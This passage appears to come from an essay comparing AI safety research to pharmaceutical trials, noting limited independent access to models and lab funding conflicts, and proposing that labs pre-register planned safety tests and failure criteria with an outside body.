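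In other ways, readers of AI safety research are worse off than readers of drug studies. Lundh and colleagues could compare company studies with a large body of independent ones. AISI could study the models' full reasoning with their cyber safeguards switched off only because the developers gave it access, and most academics get no comparable access. Drug companies pay for many trials that hospital doctors carry out, while an AI lab employs its safety researchers directly and often pays them in shares.

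Medicine's main remedy for missing results is trial registration, which doesn't depend on researchers' character. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling patients, so readers can notice when a registered trial's results never appear. A lab could do something similar by telling an outside body which safety tests it was about to run on a model and what it would count as a failure.
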